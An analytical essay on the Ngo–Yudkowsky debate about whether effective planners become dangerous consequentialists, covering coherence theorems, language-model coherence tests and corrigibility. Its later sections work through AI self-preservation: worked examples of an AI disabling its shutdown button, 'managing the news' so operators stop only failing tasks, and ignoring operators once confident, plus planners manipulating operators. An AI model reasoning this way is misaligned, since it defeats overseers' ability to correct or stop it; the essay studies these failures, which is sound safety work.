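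Corrections matter more as plans get longer. With twenty junctions, the fixed route succeeds about 1.2% of the time and the route with detours about 44%. A second detour at each junction raises this to about 85%. Soares made the general point in his other thesis, "If a plan is good enough to work, it's pretty consequentialist in practice". He expected that if a model like GPT-3 wrote a plan for saving the world, the plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions, and include steps that work against each other. Yudkowsky connected this last fault with mathematical results about coherence, which means that choices do not work against each other. Soares compared a working plan to an accurate mental picture of a maze, which a person can form only from observations that depend on where the walls are. He meant this to sound almost like a tautology.

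A near-tautology commits a person to very little. The courier's list of detours is outcome-directed but harmless, and it includes no way to get past a locked gate or bribe a guard. A plan needs ways of overcoming people only if people are among the obstacles. They are in Soares's example of the company, and they would be in most pivotal acts, which have to stop other AI projects. So the thesis supports alarm about plans for goals where people are obstacles much better than it supports alarm about effective plans in general.

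After MIRI published the log, a reader asked what such a plan funnels. The reader reasoned that the world takes only one course, so the possibilities must exist in somebody's model of it. They might be an observer's possibilities, in which case the outcome is narrow compared with what we think could have happened. Or they might be the futures the system itself considered before picking one. Rob Bensinger replied with the example of an ordinary funnel. If you find water in a container with a narrow opening and none has spilled, you can infer that someone used a funnel, even if everything that happened was bound to happen. Yudkowsky compared the question to asking how a physical system can have high entropy when it is in one exact state.

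The reader then separated systems that reach outcomes from systems that deliberate about them. Yudkowsky answered that people should forget about deliberation at first and think only about powerful outcome pumps: "Understand the work before understanding the engines". On this reading, the conservation claim is about the possibilities an observer can list. The courier fits it, because we can list the eight patterns of open and closed junctions even though the instructions contain no model of them. But fires and black holes, as the reader pointed out, also produce the same outcome from many starting points, and nobody would say that their behavior was selected for its results. The claim therefore has to be restricted, perhaps to systems that people could point at a different target. Even then, it would take a further argument to show that a machine which reaches outcomes must contain something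 that deliberates about them.

### Planners that do not act

Ngo first suggested a system that writes plans for people to read but carries none of them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, its safety does not obviously depend on whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. This argument is convincing when nobody understands the sequence, but less so when readers can follow the plan and might reject it.

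Soares raised another difficulty with written plans in a comment on Raemon's January 2022 post, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* In the post, Raemon retells the argument as a partly fictional dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about what happens if someone asks an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Soares argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A biologist's plan would need a separate branch for every possible result of each experiment. Even the courier with twenty junctions, each open or closed, faces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns. Specifying a reasoner that works out what to do as the results come in takes far less space.

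Soares therefore expected one of four outputs from the oracle. The first two, a report that it had found no plan or that it had run out of time and memory, would be useless. The third was a plan that involves running some other reasoner, which people would then have to align. The fourth was a series of requests for observations as events unfold, each followed by a single action that people can't interpret. In that case the oracle is acting in the world through its operators, and they have to align it like any other agent. Soares allowed that a huge amount of high-speed trial and error might cure cancer without any of this, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

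Another commenter doubted that the only alternatives are an enormous list and a full reasoner. A good chess coach might be able to write a few pages that help a beginner beat one particular opponent, based on patterns in that opponent's play. The courier's rule, "if the road is closed, take the detour", similarly replaces a million entries with one line. Soares agreed that people can compress plans to some degree without a full reasoner. How far this works for a hard real-world goal is an empirical question, and the comments contain no example on the scale of a pivotal act.

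The next possible safeguard was human approval of the plans. Ngo anticipated Yudkowsky's answer that a planner trained on human feedback about its plans may learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky added that a planner that selects for people pressing "approve" is still selecting for a consequence. Even if this problem went away and people got exactly the planner they asked for, he argued, its plans would still lead to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. He therefore compared asking for a non-consequentialist planner to asking for "nonwet water". He said that someone with no preference among outcomes might as well lie on the ground twitching at random.

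This is a good answer to whether a planner can avoid consequentialism, but it does not settle whether approval can make a consequentialist planner safe. That depends on how well people can judge plans. Raemon doubted that they could reliably recognize unfriendly plans, and thought they would have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Some commenters tried to quantify this. Suppose there are r bad plans for every good one, and reviewers approve all the good plans but mistakenly approve a fraction ε of the bad ones. They then approve r × ε bad plans for every good one. If r is 100 and ε is one in a million, they approve one bad plan for every 10,000 good ones. If r is 10⁵⁰ and ε is the same, they approve 10⁴⁴ bad plans for every good one.

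More checks reduce ε only if they do not all make the same mistakes. The result depends mostly on r, which nobody in the discussion could measure. In the dialogue, Raemon and Wentworth count over all possible plans, most of which fail. They say that most of the plans that work involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. But an AI's training makes some plans far more likely than others, so it does not pick at random from all possible plans. People can change r by changing what the AI can output.

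One commenter on Raemon's post imagined an AI that can only specify a chemical mixture to inject into cancer patients. A mixture that released nanobots to seize power and then do cancer research would be far more complicated than a drug, so a search would probably find the drug first. If the AI can instead upload a program to a server, it must gain a good deal of power before it can help a patient at all. The first AI's narrow output makes it safer, but also means it can do much less. Still, a drug for cancer would be enormously valuable, so the trade-off is milder than the conservation claim might suggest.

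Of Ngo's proposals, the *hypothetical planner* won the largest concession from Yudkowsky. This system would write plans for situations described to it but not carry them out. Ngo imagined describing a situation that nobody is actually in. The plan would achieve some goal if the situation were real, but the system would not be trying to achieve anything in the world where it was running. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent idea and said that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Two days later, Ngo summarized Yudkowsky's position as being that it was only "slightly safer".

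Yudkowsky had several reasons for thinking the planner was still dangerous. Gradient descent on hypothetical situations alone might not produce a system that cares only about them. A plan that would kill or manipulate its operators in the imagined situation might also do so when real operators read it. And someone could turn the planner into the dangerous consequentialist Ngo had wanted to avoid just by describing the actual world to it. Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was one but said the planner was only one line of code away from the dangerous system.

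That line of code matters more than he suggested. If a planner becomes dangerous only when someone gives it the real world to plan for, its makers can keep it safe by not doing that and by locking it up so that nobody else can. This would be much better than an AI that acts against its makers by itself. But they want the planner for a real problem, and the more closely the imagined situation resembles the real one, the more useful the plans are and the less safety there is in the situation being hypothetical.

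Ngo then suggested that training might make the planner mostly cooperative, so that it spent 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He also doubted that the AI would divide its work in this way. To a time machine that makes paperclips, he argued, deceiving a person nearby and bending the wire are both just outputs that lead to paperclips. When Ngo later summarized him as saying that no training could produce the 99% planner, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim to the training methods people would come up with first.

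The last proposal was to let the AI output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He said he could easily write a safe program that prints a short plan for saving the world, such as one that tells Ngo to do it. He argued that if a short plan is useful, either people could have thought of it themselves or it was hard to find, and the AI had to understand many complicated things about the world and steer through them. When Yudkowsky asked what plan he had in mind, Ngo said he wasn't thinking of a particular one and only wanted to get clearer about consequentialism.

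But some things, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find and easy to check. A short plan also leaves less room for hidden steps than a long one, although an AI can mislead people by choosing which of two short plans to show them. So the proposal would reduce the danger for plans that people can check once they see them. This leaves open whether any such plan would be enough for a pivotal act, and Ngo had no example of one.

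### From effective plans to dangerous machines

It is easy to hear the whole argument as one claim, but it contains at least three:

1. A plan that reliably achieves a hard goal is outcome-directed.
2. A machine that can find such plans is close in design to a dangerous agent.
3. Such a machine will pursue goals of its own.

Effective plans are outcome-directed almost by definition. A plan that reaches one narrow result in many different circumstances must respond to those circumstances in ways that lead to the result, as the courier's detours show. No experiment on AI systems could refute this claim, so it predicts very little about any particular AI.

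Yudkowsky used an analogy with cars to explain the closeness in design. An AI trained only to drive red cars may never drive a blue one, or need to, but almost everything it has learned would also work for a blue car. He accepted that someone could in principle build a driver of red cars that is incapable of driving blue ones, but he expected the first one gradient descent found to be able to drive both. Similarly, he thought an AI good enough at designing nanosystems would be close to one that is good at manipulating people, unless its makers did special work to keep the two apart.

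The analogy clarifies the idea but assumes what he needed to show. We know that color makes no difference to driving, but we don't know whether understanding molecules and understanding people have as much in common, which depends on what training actually produces. Yudkowsky's evidence was that people design cars without a brain area for car design, and that GPT-3 transferred skills across subjects more than even he had expected. Ngo replied that people who don't know how various abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas for them, would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

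Ngo pressed the point in a comment on Raemon's post. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout the dialogue with other tasks, in roughly increasing order of difficulty: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, yet it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs have beaten grandmasters without becoming dangerous. Ngo was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he wanted to know why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks.

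The best answers concerned the environment in which the AI has to work. A chess program searches only through positions on a board, which its makers can describe completely, so its options never include drugging its opponent. A company has to deal with the whole world. One commenter thought a program might make a billion dollars just by trading stocks well, but that building a real product in a competitive industry was different, because a program able to outwit competitors would be close to outwitting people in general. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody could say. The question matters a lot because he hoped that some AI below the danger threshold could do enough of the necessary work.

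The inference that a system able to find plans will also have goals of its own is weaker still, and Yudkowsky did not rely on it in his reply about the hypothetical planner. He worried that people would imagine a deep difference in "agentiness" between a planner with drives and one without. He argued that the planner without drives becomes dangerous as soon as someone describes the real world to it. An AI that clearly had no goals of its own would therefore not refute him, though it would be good news, because it would leave the dangerous decision to people.

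Another commenter on Raemon's post observed that skill at finding plans may not even require stable goals. A person who sets out to clean the kitchen for five minutes will direct every action toward that goal, but someone who spends months looking for a new job may well want something different before the search is over. People are better at finding plans than any other animal, and their goals still change with what they learn and what others tell them. A plan that steers events toward one outcome over many years would need a more stable goal. An AI that helps with a series of shorter tasks might not need one, and whether training would give it one anyway is a question for experiment.

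Veedrac's 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* shows how a language model without goals could still lead to disaster. The model remembers nothing between queries and can run for only about ten seconds at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that queries the same model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

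The owner in the story does not run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders. Or one of the many copies of the model might have written code to fix the poor coordination among them, and the result might have grown into a large, self-improving system devoted to paperclips. Nobody trained the model to become an agent. It output a program that acts as one because that was an effective answer to the question. Veedrac was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had remarked that both sides of the 2021 debate used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like".

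Veedrac differs from Yudkowsky on the role of search. As Veedrac understands him, Yudkowsky puts search at the center of the danger, but in Veedrac's story search happens only during training and in the program that the model writes. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from very good answers in general, because some of the best ways to achieve almost anything would kill people. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* found this too metaphorical, took Veedrac to be claiming that agency has nothing to do with optimization power, and called that claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two.

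The story depends on a weaker claim, that a model gives a far better answer than anything its training rewarded. Veedrac admits that nothing in the training aimed at answers this good, and a model trained to predict ordinary text might just as well keep recommending shops. Someone must also run the program, so the owner's caution is a real protection as long as every other owner is equally careful.

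## Do coherence theorems support the argument?

Yudkowsky also had a mathematical reason to expect that capable AIs would choose actions by their outcomes. Near the end of the September 8 session, he told Ngo that a mind trained on difficult enough problems has to become coherent, because otherwise the parts of its thinking interfere with each other. Several theorems link coherent choices to the expected utility rule, and Yudkowsky thought that people who worked through them would see why capable minds approximate that rule. Critics replied that the theorems prove much less than he thought, and Ngo asked what correct predictions had ever come from the idea.

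### Losing apples

In that day's log with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave an example about fruit. Suppose you buy an object for five apples on Monday, trade it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trade the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look reasonable by itself, but together they leave you with one apple fewer. If you start with 20 apples and keep making the same trades, after 16 rounds you have 4 left, too few to buy the object again. Philosophers and economists call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

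Training and evolution both select against losses like this. Each correction changes only a small part of the mind, but Yudkowsky thought that after a great many corrections the parts behave roughly as if something were maximizing expected utility, although no part calculates it. He called this an "imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure" and compared it with arithmetic. A person who does a long calculation correctly ends up with a true statement about numbers, even though nothing in the brain checks each step against every number.

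But training removes a losing pattern only if it comes up during training and lowers the score. An AI that never had to trade fruit in training could keep preferences that would make it lose apples. On September 14 Yudkowsky partly answered this by saying that human coherence had carried over to new environments because the pattern behind it is simple, even though the brain is large. That is a claim about what training tends to find, and no theorem about preferences can establish it.

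### What the theorems prove

The best-known of these theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. Write X ≽ Y if an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
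- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The theorem doesn't show that an agent loses apples by breaking an axiom. Showing that requires a money pump, which has its own assumptions. The agent has to care about the fruit it ends up with and keep the same preferences throughout. The simplest pumps also work only if the agent doesn't foresee the later trades, though philosophers have designed others that exploit an agent with foresight.

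A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti comes closer to what Yudkowsky described, because it involves a guaranteed loss. As the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) states it in *Revealed Rationality*, an agent's stated probabilities fit some consistent probability measure if and only if nobody can construct a *Dutch book* against them, which is a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain also at 0.6. The forecaster should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 1.20 and always pay back 1. But the theorem is only about beliefs, and a forecaster with consistent beliefs might want anything or nothing.

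### Shah's twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, who later debated Yudkowsky in the November log, argued that coherence does not imply goal-directed behavior. He showed that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the action that the agent takes next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can be defined so that whatever the agent does earns the highest possible score. Shah's examples included a robot that just twitches. Even if a random number generator drives its motors, the robot counts as an expected-utility maximizer, but it will not gather resources or stop anyone from switching it off.

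The trick works because this utility function covers whole histories, including the agent's own actions, and not just how the world turns out. Likewise, the person with the apples may enjoy trading enough to give up an apple each round. So nobody can call a series of choices self-defeating without knowing what the agent cares about. Shah did expect people to build goal-directed AI, but he thought they would do so because of what they want from AI and how they train it.

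In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought Shah had missed a connection. If it is useful to model a system as maximizing utility, its behavior will look goal-directed. Shah's formula is not a useful model, because writing down the utility function U requires already knowing everything the robot will do. A utility function that predicts behavior in new situations has to be much simpler than a list of the behavior.

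Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments may discourage behavior even when they permit it. A commenter on Shah's post explained how training could do this. Suppose an AI will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, or a cherry for a banana. A trader can take it around the circle and collect three cents. The AI could still be called rational if it likes going in circles. But reinforcement learning usually scores an AI on later results, so an AI with that preference would score badly until training removed it.

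This is the best reply to Shah, but it no longer derives the conclusion from mathematics alone. As another commenter pointed out, the argument now needs a separate premise that training makes the AI care about outcomes. That premise is plausible for an AI that learns by writing programs that must pass tests. But companies also train their models to refuse certain requests and follow instructions, which rewards them partly for how they act. Such a model could have lasting preferences about its own conduct, and nothing in the theorems implies that those preferences are mistaken.

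### Incomplete preferences

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, questioned a different assumption. One strategy *dominates* another if it never does worse and does better in at least one situation. Thornley defined a "coherence theorem" as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them is a coherence theorem in this sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assumed completeness.

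Suppose you can't choose between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea. If you were exactly indifferent, adding $10 to the mountain holiday would decide it. Most people would still be torn, even though they would rather have the mountains with $10 than without, so their preferences are incomplete. A trader might try to exploit this by offering you the sea holiday in exchange for the mountain holiday and the $10, and then offering you the mountain holiday back, without the $10, in exchange for the sea. You have no preference against either swap, but if you accept both you are $10 worse off.

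Thornley answered with a simple rule that you never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once you give up the mountains with $10 for the sea, you can keep the sea but can't trade it for the mountains alone. You avoid the loss without deciding which holiday is better. Thornley later used incomplete preferences in a proposal for AI that lets people shut it down.

A critic in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* said the title was plainly wrong because the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. The critic also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it. Others suggested an AI that copies human values along with their gaps, or one that recognizes unfamiliar situations and does nothing in them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents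 with incomplete preferences* that such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and that decision theory should change to advise people who have them.

However, Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that if enough options are available, an agent with incomplete preferences must violate either independence or another plausible principle. Under that principle, if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. To see how an agent can violate it, suppose the agent rates everything on two scales and prefers one option to another exactly when its expected score is higher on both. Option A scores 3 and 0, option B scores 0 and 3, and option C scores 1 and 1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to C. But a coin flip between A and B has an expected score of 1.5 on each scale, so the agent prefers the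 coin flip to C.

That is strange, but it isn't a certain loss, so Thornley's point about the theorems stands. A better reason to expect complete preferences is that companies usually train AI by scoring each output with a single number, and such scores rank every pair of outputs. This pushes toward completeness, although a trained AI need not adopt that ranking, just as people don't rank their options by reproductive success even though evolution selected for it.

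### Ngo asks for advance predictions

On September 14, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of an hour discussing the evidence for expected utility theory. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky counted the predictive successes of economics as important support. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained people on the savanna and they had gone to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions that someone had made using the theory. Yudkowsky answered that there weren't many, because people had usually made the same predictions earlier from common sense.

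Yudkowsky compared this with evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by natural selection. He imagined telling a skeptic that the theory predicts people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction, and the skeptic replying that everybody already knew this. Yudkowsky thought the skeptic overlooked how different things could have been, since without natural selection organisms might just as well want to roll down hills. Ngo agreed that familiar facts can support a theory. But he pointed out that the theory of evolution has also led to new predictions, and that people often misapply evolutionary psychology in ways that are hard to detect without new predictions to test.

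Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction. He said that if people train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to "value aspects of outcomes with weights, and weight possible paths through time". It will then usually, and roughly, multiply these two kinds of weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, so Ngo asked again for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky replied with the example that when a regulation stops people from making money in some way, they look for a way around it. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimization, so people have to reason from what they already know about those two.

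Ngo's demand was fair, because the facts about humans do not favor Yudkowsky's view over Ngo's. Yudkowsky thought people pursue goals because solving hard problems requires it. Ngo thought they do so largely because natural selection favored ancestors who sought power and survived in a harsh environment. Both views are consistent with humans having landed on the moon, but they have different implications for an AI that learns mainly by answering questions.

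Yudkowsky also said that Ngo would have to do "homework exercises" to grasp his concept of utility, but that he didn't know how to set them. One might be to take an agent, perhaps a person, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and find a way to pump money from it. He suggested doing this a few dozen times. Such practice might well teach someone to notice inconsistency, but every exercise assumes that the agent wants the money, so it wouldn't show whether a trained network wants things in that way, which Ngo doubted.

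After MIRI published the log, one reader offered the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, using energy in the process. The reader predicted that we could assign every such substance a value at any given time, and that the cell would suppress reactions that turn more valuable substances into less valuable ones. An exception that served no purpose would be strong evidence against the theory. The reader knew of no experiments on this. If the prediction held, it would show that evolution produces efficient cells, but it would not by itself show what gradient descent produces.

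Ngo also said that Yudkowsky was relying too much on one very abstract idea, and that he had done so before. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had stressed *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it. AI then advanced quickly because companies trained larger networks on more chips, without AIs redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he had missed this, but said his argument had been correct about a different subject, what happens once AI gets near human level. He had claimed that self-improvement would then take it far beyond that level, and he said nothing had refuted this. Ngo answered that such arguments tacitly assume that nothing else will make the idea much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should state such assumptions explicitly.

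Yudkowsky thought another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible, but that nobody should count on one that made alignment easier. When Ngo asked how likely such a "miracle" was to save people, Yudkowsky would only say less than 10%, partly because people were not ready to take advantage of one. The comparison with 2008 shows that a sound argument about very capable AI can be a poor guide to the AI that comes before it, and Ngo's hopes rested on that earlier AI. The comparison does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism.

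### Tests on language models

Researchers can now give coherence tests to language models, and Andrews reviews many of these tests. One kind, from economics, checks whether a set of purchases fits any utility function. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. Economists measure the inconsistency by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. A consistent shopper scores 1, and this one scores 0.8 because each $10 budget would have to shrink to $8.

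In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks of this type, covering risk, time, social preferences and food. By Andrews's account, its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. That is impressive for a model that showed few signs of planning. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were fewer chances for its choices to contradict each other. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a particular expert, such as an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent, so it is unclear whether these tests measure the preferences of the model or of the character it is playing.

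*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction. They had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utility functions to the choices. In Andrews's summary, larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms, and some had objectionable goals. However, a model that must pick one of two options cannot answer that it has no preference, so the design does not really test completeness. Researchers could test it by improving one option and checking whether the model still has no preference, as with the $10 and the holidays. Choices in a questionnaire are also weak evidence of how a model divides its effort when working on a problem.

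Other tests have found a lot of incoherence in language models. Tak and colleagues reported in 2026 that models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though much less when they used more reasoning. In 2025, Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps that worked against models. Paleka and colleagues asked models for forecasts of logically related events and found substantial contradictions, even in models that reason at length. Chandak and colleagues later trained models only to forecast more accurately, and the models' forecasts also contradicted each other less on Paleka's test.

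Chandak's result is the best evidence here for the process Yudkowsky described, because the training rewarded success and coherence improved without being the target. But the result concerns beliefs, not goals. Andrews also stresses that coherence does not determine what an agent wants. A model that consistently wanted to follow its operators' instructions could pass all of these tests.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports a different kind of experiment, about how models fail. Its authors ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts. For a numerical answer ŷ whose correct value is y, the average squared error is

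E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − y)² + Var(ŷ).

The first part is bias, the error that remains after averaging over many runs, and the second is variance, the scatter between runs. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. The error of an AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be mostly bias.

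They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This does not necessarily contradict Tak's result that reasoning helps, because Tak measured whether choices fit together and this paper measured what kind of mistakes remain. Incoherence is also variance's share of the error, so it can rise while total error falls. If bias falls from 8 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 20% to 75% even though both have improved. The finding is therefore evidence against expecting today's models to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but weaker evidence about the plans they complete successfully, which were Yudkowsky's concern.

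## Why would an effective plan resist correction?

An effective plan is one that works despite obstacles, and an AI's builders will sometimes become an obstacle because they want to stop or change what it is doing. They may find that they gave it the wrong goal, or that it is pursuing the right goal in a way they didn't foresee. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that skill at planning works against corrigibility, even in an AI that doesn't fear death or resent its makers.

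### Fog, mirrors and operators

In his notes on the first log between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares compared a good plan to a laser. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances because its light waves move in step, and the steps of a good plan likewise support one another. To hit a small, distant target, the plan needs some way to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. In this analogy, shutting the AI down scatters the beam, and changing its goal puts a mirror in the way. The AI's makers want a plan that corrects for almost every disturbance except the ones they cause, which Soares called "a very unnatural sort of object".

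The courier with the list of detours has the same problem. Suppose the sender discovers that the parcel holds the wrong medicine and parks a van across the road to stop the delivery. Following the rule "if the road is closed, take the detour", the courier drives around the van as they would any other roadblock, without any hostility to the sender. The sender could add "unless I closed the road myself", which would cover vans. But the sender might also phone or send a colleague, and each of these needs another exception unless the courier understands in general what it means for the sender to want the delivery stopped.

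Yudkowsky liked the analogy and said it conveyed why corrigibility is contrary to powerful planning and "not just an orthogonal property" of it. If the two were orthogonal, or independent, people could build a strong planner first and make it corrigible afterward, just as they can build a fast car and then paint it red. But if they are contrary, training that makes the planner better at getting past obstacles also makes it better at getting past its operators.

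As evidence, Yudkowsky cited a workshop where people had spent several days proposing ever more complicated systems that would let people shut them down without steering people into doing it. Every proposal had failed. He also dismissed solutions published by people outside MIRI, such as a system that learns only from situations it has already been in. If its trainers don't update it on shutdowns, it never learns to avoid them. But a planner that can imagine new situations will anticipate a shutdown even if it has never experienced one.

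One group's failure over a few days is weak evidence that a problem is very hard. The example about imagination is better, because it identifies what a safe but limited system lacks and why a stronger one would have it.

### The shutdown button

Arbital's *Shutdown problem* describes the simplest case, an advanced AI with a button that makes it suspend itself safely to disk. The AI must not object to the button or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Even an AI whose only goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to do both, because it can't bring coffee while suspended.

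Suppose the AI values a finished task at 10 and a stopped one at 0. The operators will press the button with probability 0.3, and disabling it costs the AI 1. Its expected utilities are

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

so it disables the button. In general, it does so whenever the probability of a press times the value of the task exceeds the cost of tampering. Here 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 1. If the operators pressed the button only 5% of the time, the AI would leave it alone. It would also leave it alone if better security raised the cost of tampering to 4. A more valuable task or a more skillful AI has the opposite effect.

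In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would not lead an AI to resist correction. They wanted the AI to shut down safely when someone presses a shutdown button, without trying to cause or prevent the press, and to build the same behavior into any new systems it creates. One approach is *utility indifference*, which gives the AI enough utility to make up for what it would lose by being stopped. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

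Compensating the AI for being stopped removes its reason to disable the button but gives it no reason to keep the button working. If the AI also gets 10 when the operators stop it, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, while disabling it still yields 9. But if the button breaks by accident and repairing it subtracts 1, the AI gets 10 by finishing the task with the broken button and 9 by repairing it, whether or not the operators then stop it. So it never repairs the button. It likewise has no reason to accept a loss to put a button on any new system it builds.

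The compensation, C, also has to be about right. Suppose the AI can get itself stopped, perhaps by doing something alarming, at a loss of 1 in utility. Leaving the button alone yields 7 + 0.3C, disabling it yields 9, and provoking a press yields C − 1. Leaving the button alone is best only if C is between about 6.7 and 11.4. If the AI gets better at tampering, so that disabling the button and provoking a press each lose it only 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1. The makers of a very capable AI would therefore have to know almost exactly how much it values finishing its task.

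They could instead set the compensation automatically, as the average value the AI gets when nobody presses the button. This leads to a problem researchers call "managing the news". Suppose half of all tasks fail, a success is worth 10 and a failure is worth 0. If the operators press the button at random, the AI averages 5. But if it arranges for them to press only when a task is failing, every task that continues is a success, so the compensation rises to 10 and the AI gets 10 every time.

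MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), reports that no proposal had yet met all the requirements and calls the problem "wide-open". Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and his co-authors had objected that such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this less serious than they did. How serious it is depends partly on whether the AI can reach the shutdown button itself. If it can, it has no need to manipulate anyone, but it will press the button before doing any useful work unless its makers keep the button out of reach until the work is done.

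### Fully updated deference

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed making an AI uncertain about what people want. The AI then has a reason to let people stop it, because someone who tries to may know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky told Ngo that this leads to the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which the AI defers to people only while it can still learn from them.

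Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the operators and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. If it lets the operators decide, and they judge plans correctly 95% of the time, the expected value is

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.05 × (−10) = 5.5

so it defers. Later, after studying people for a long time, it is 99.9% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is now worth 9.98 and deferring only about 9.49, because the operators sometimes stop good plans by mistake. The AI therefore ignores them. It changes over at 95%, when it starts to think itself more reliable than they are.

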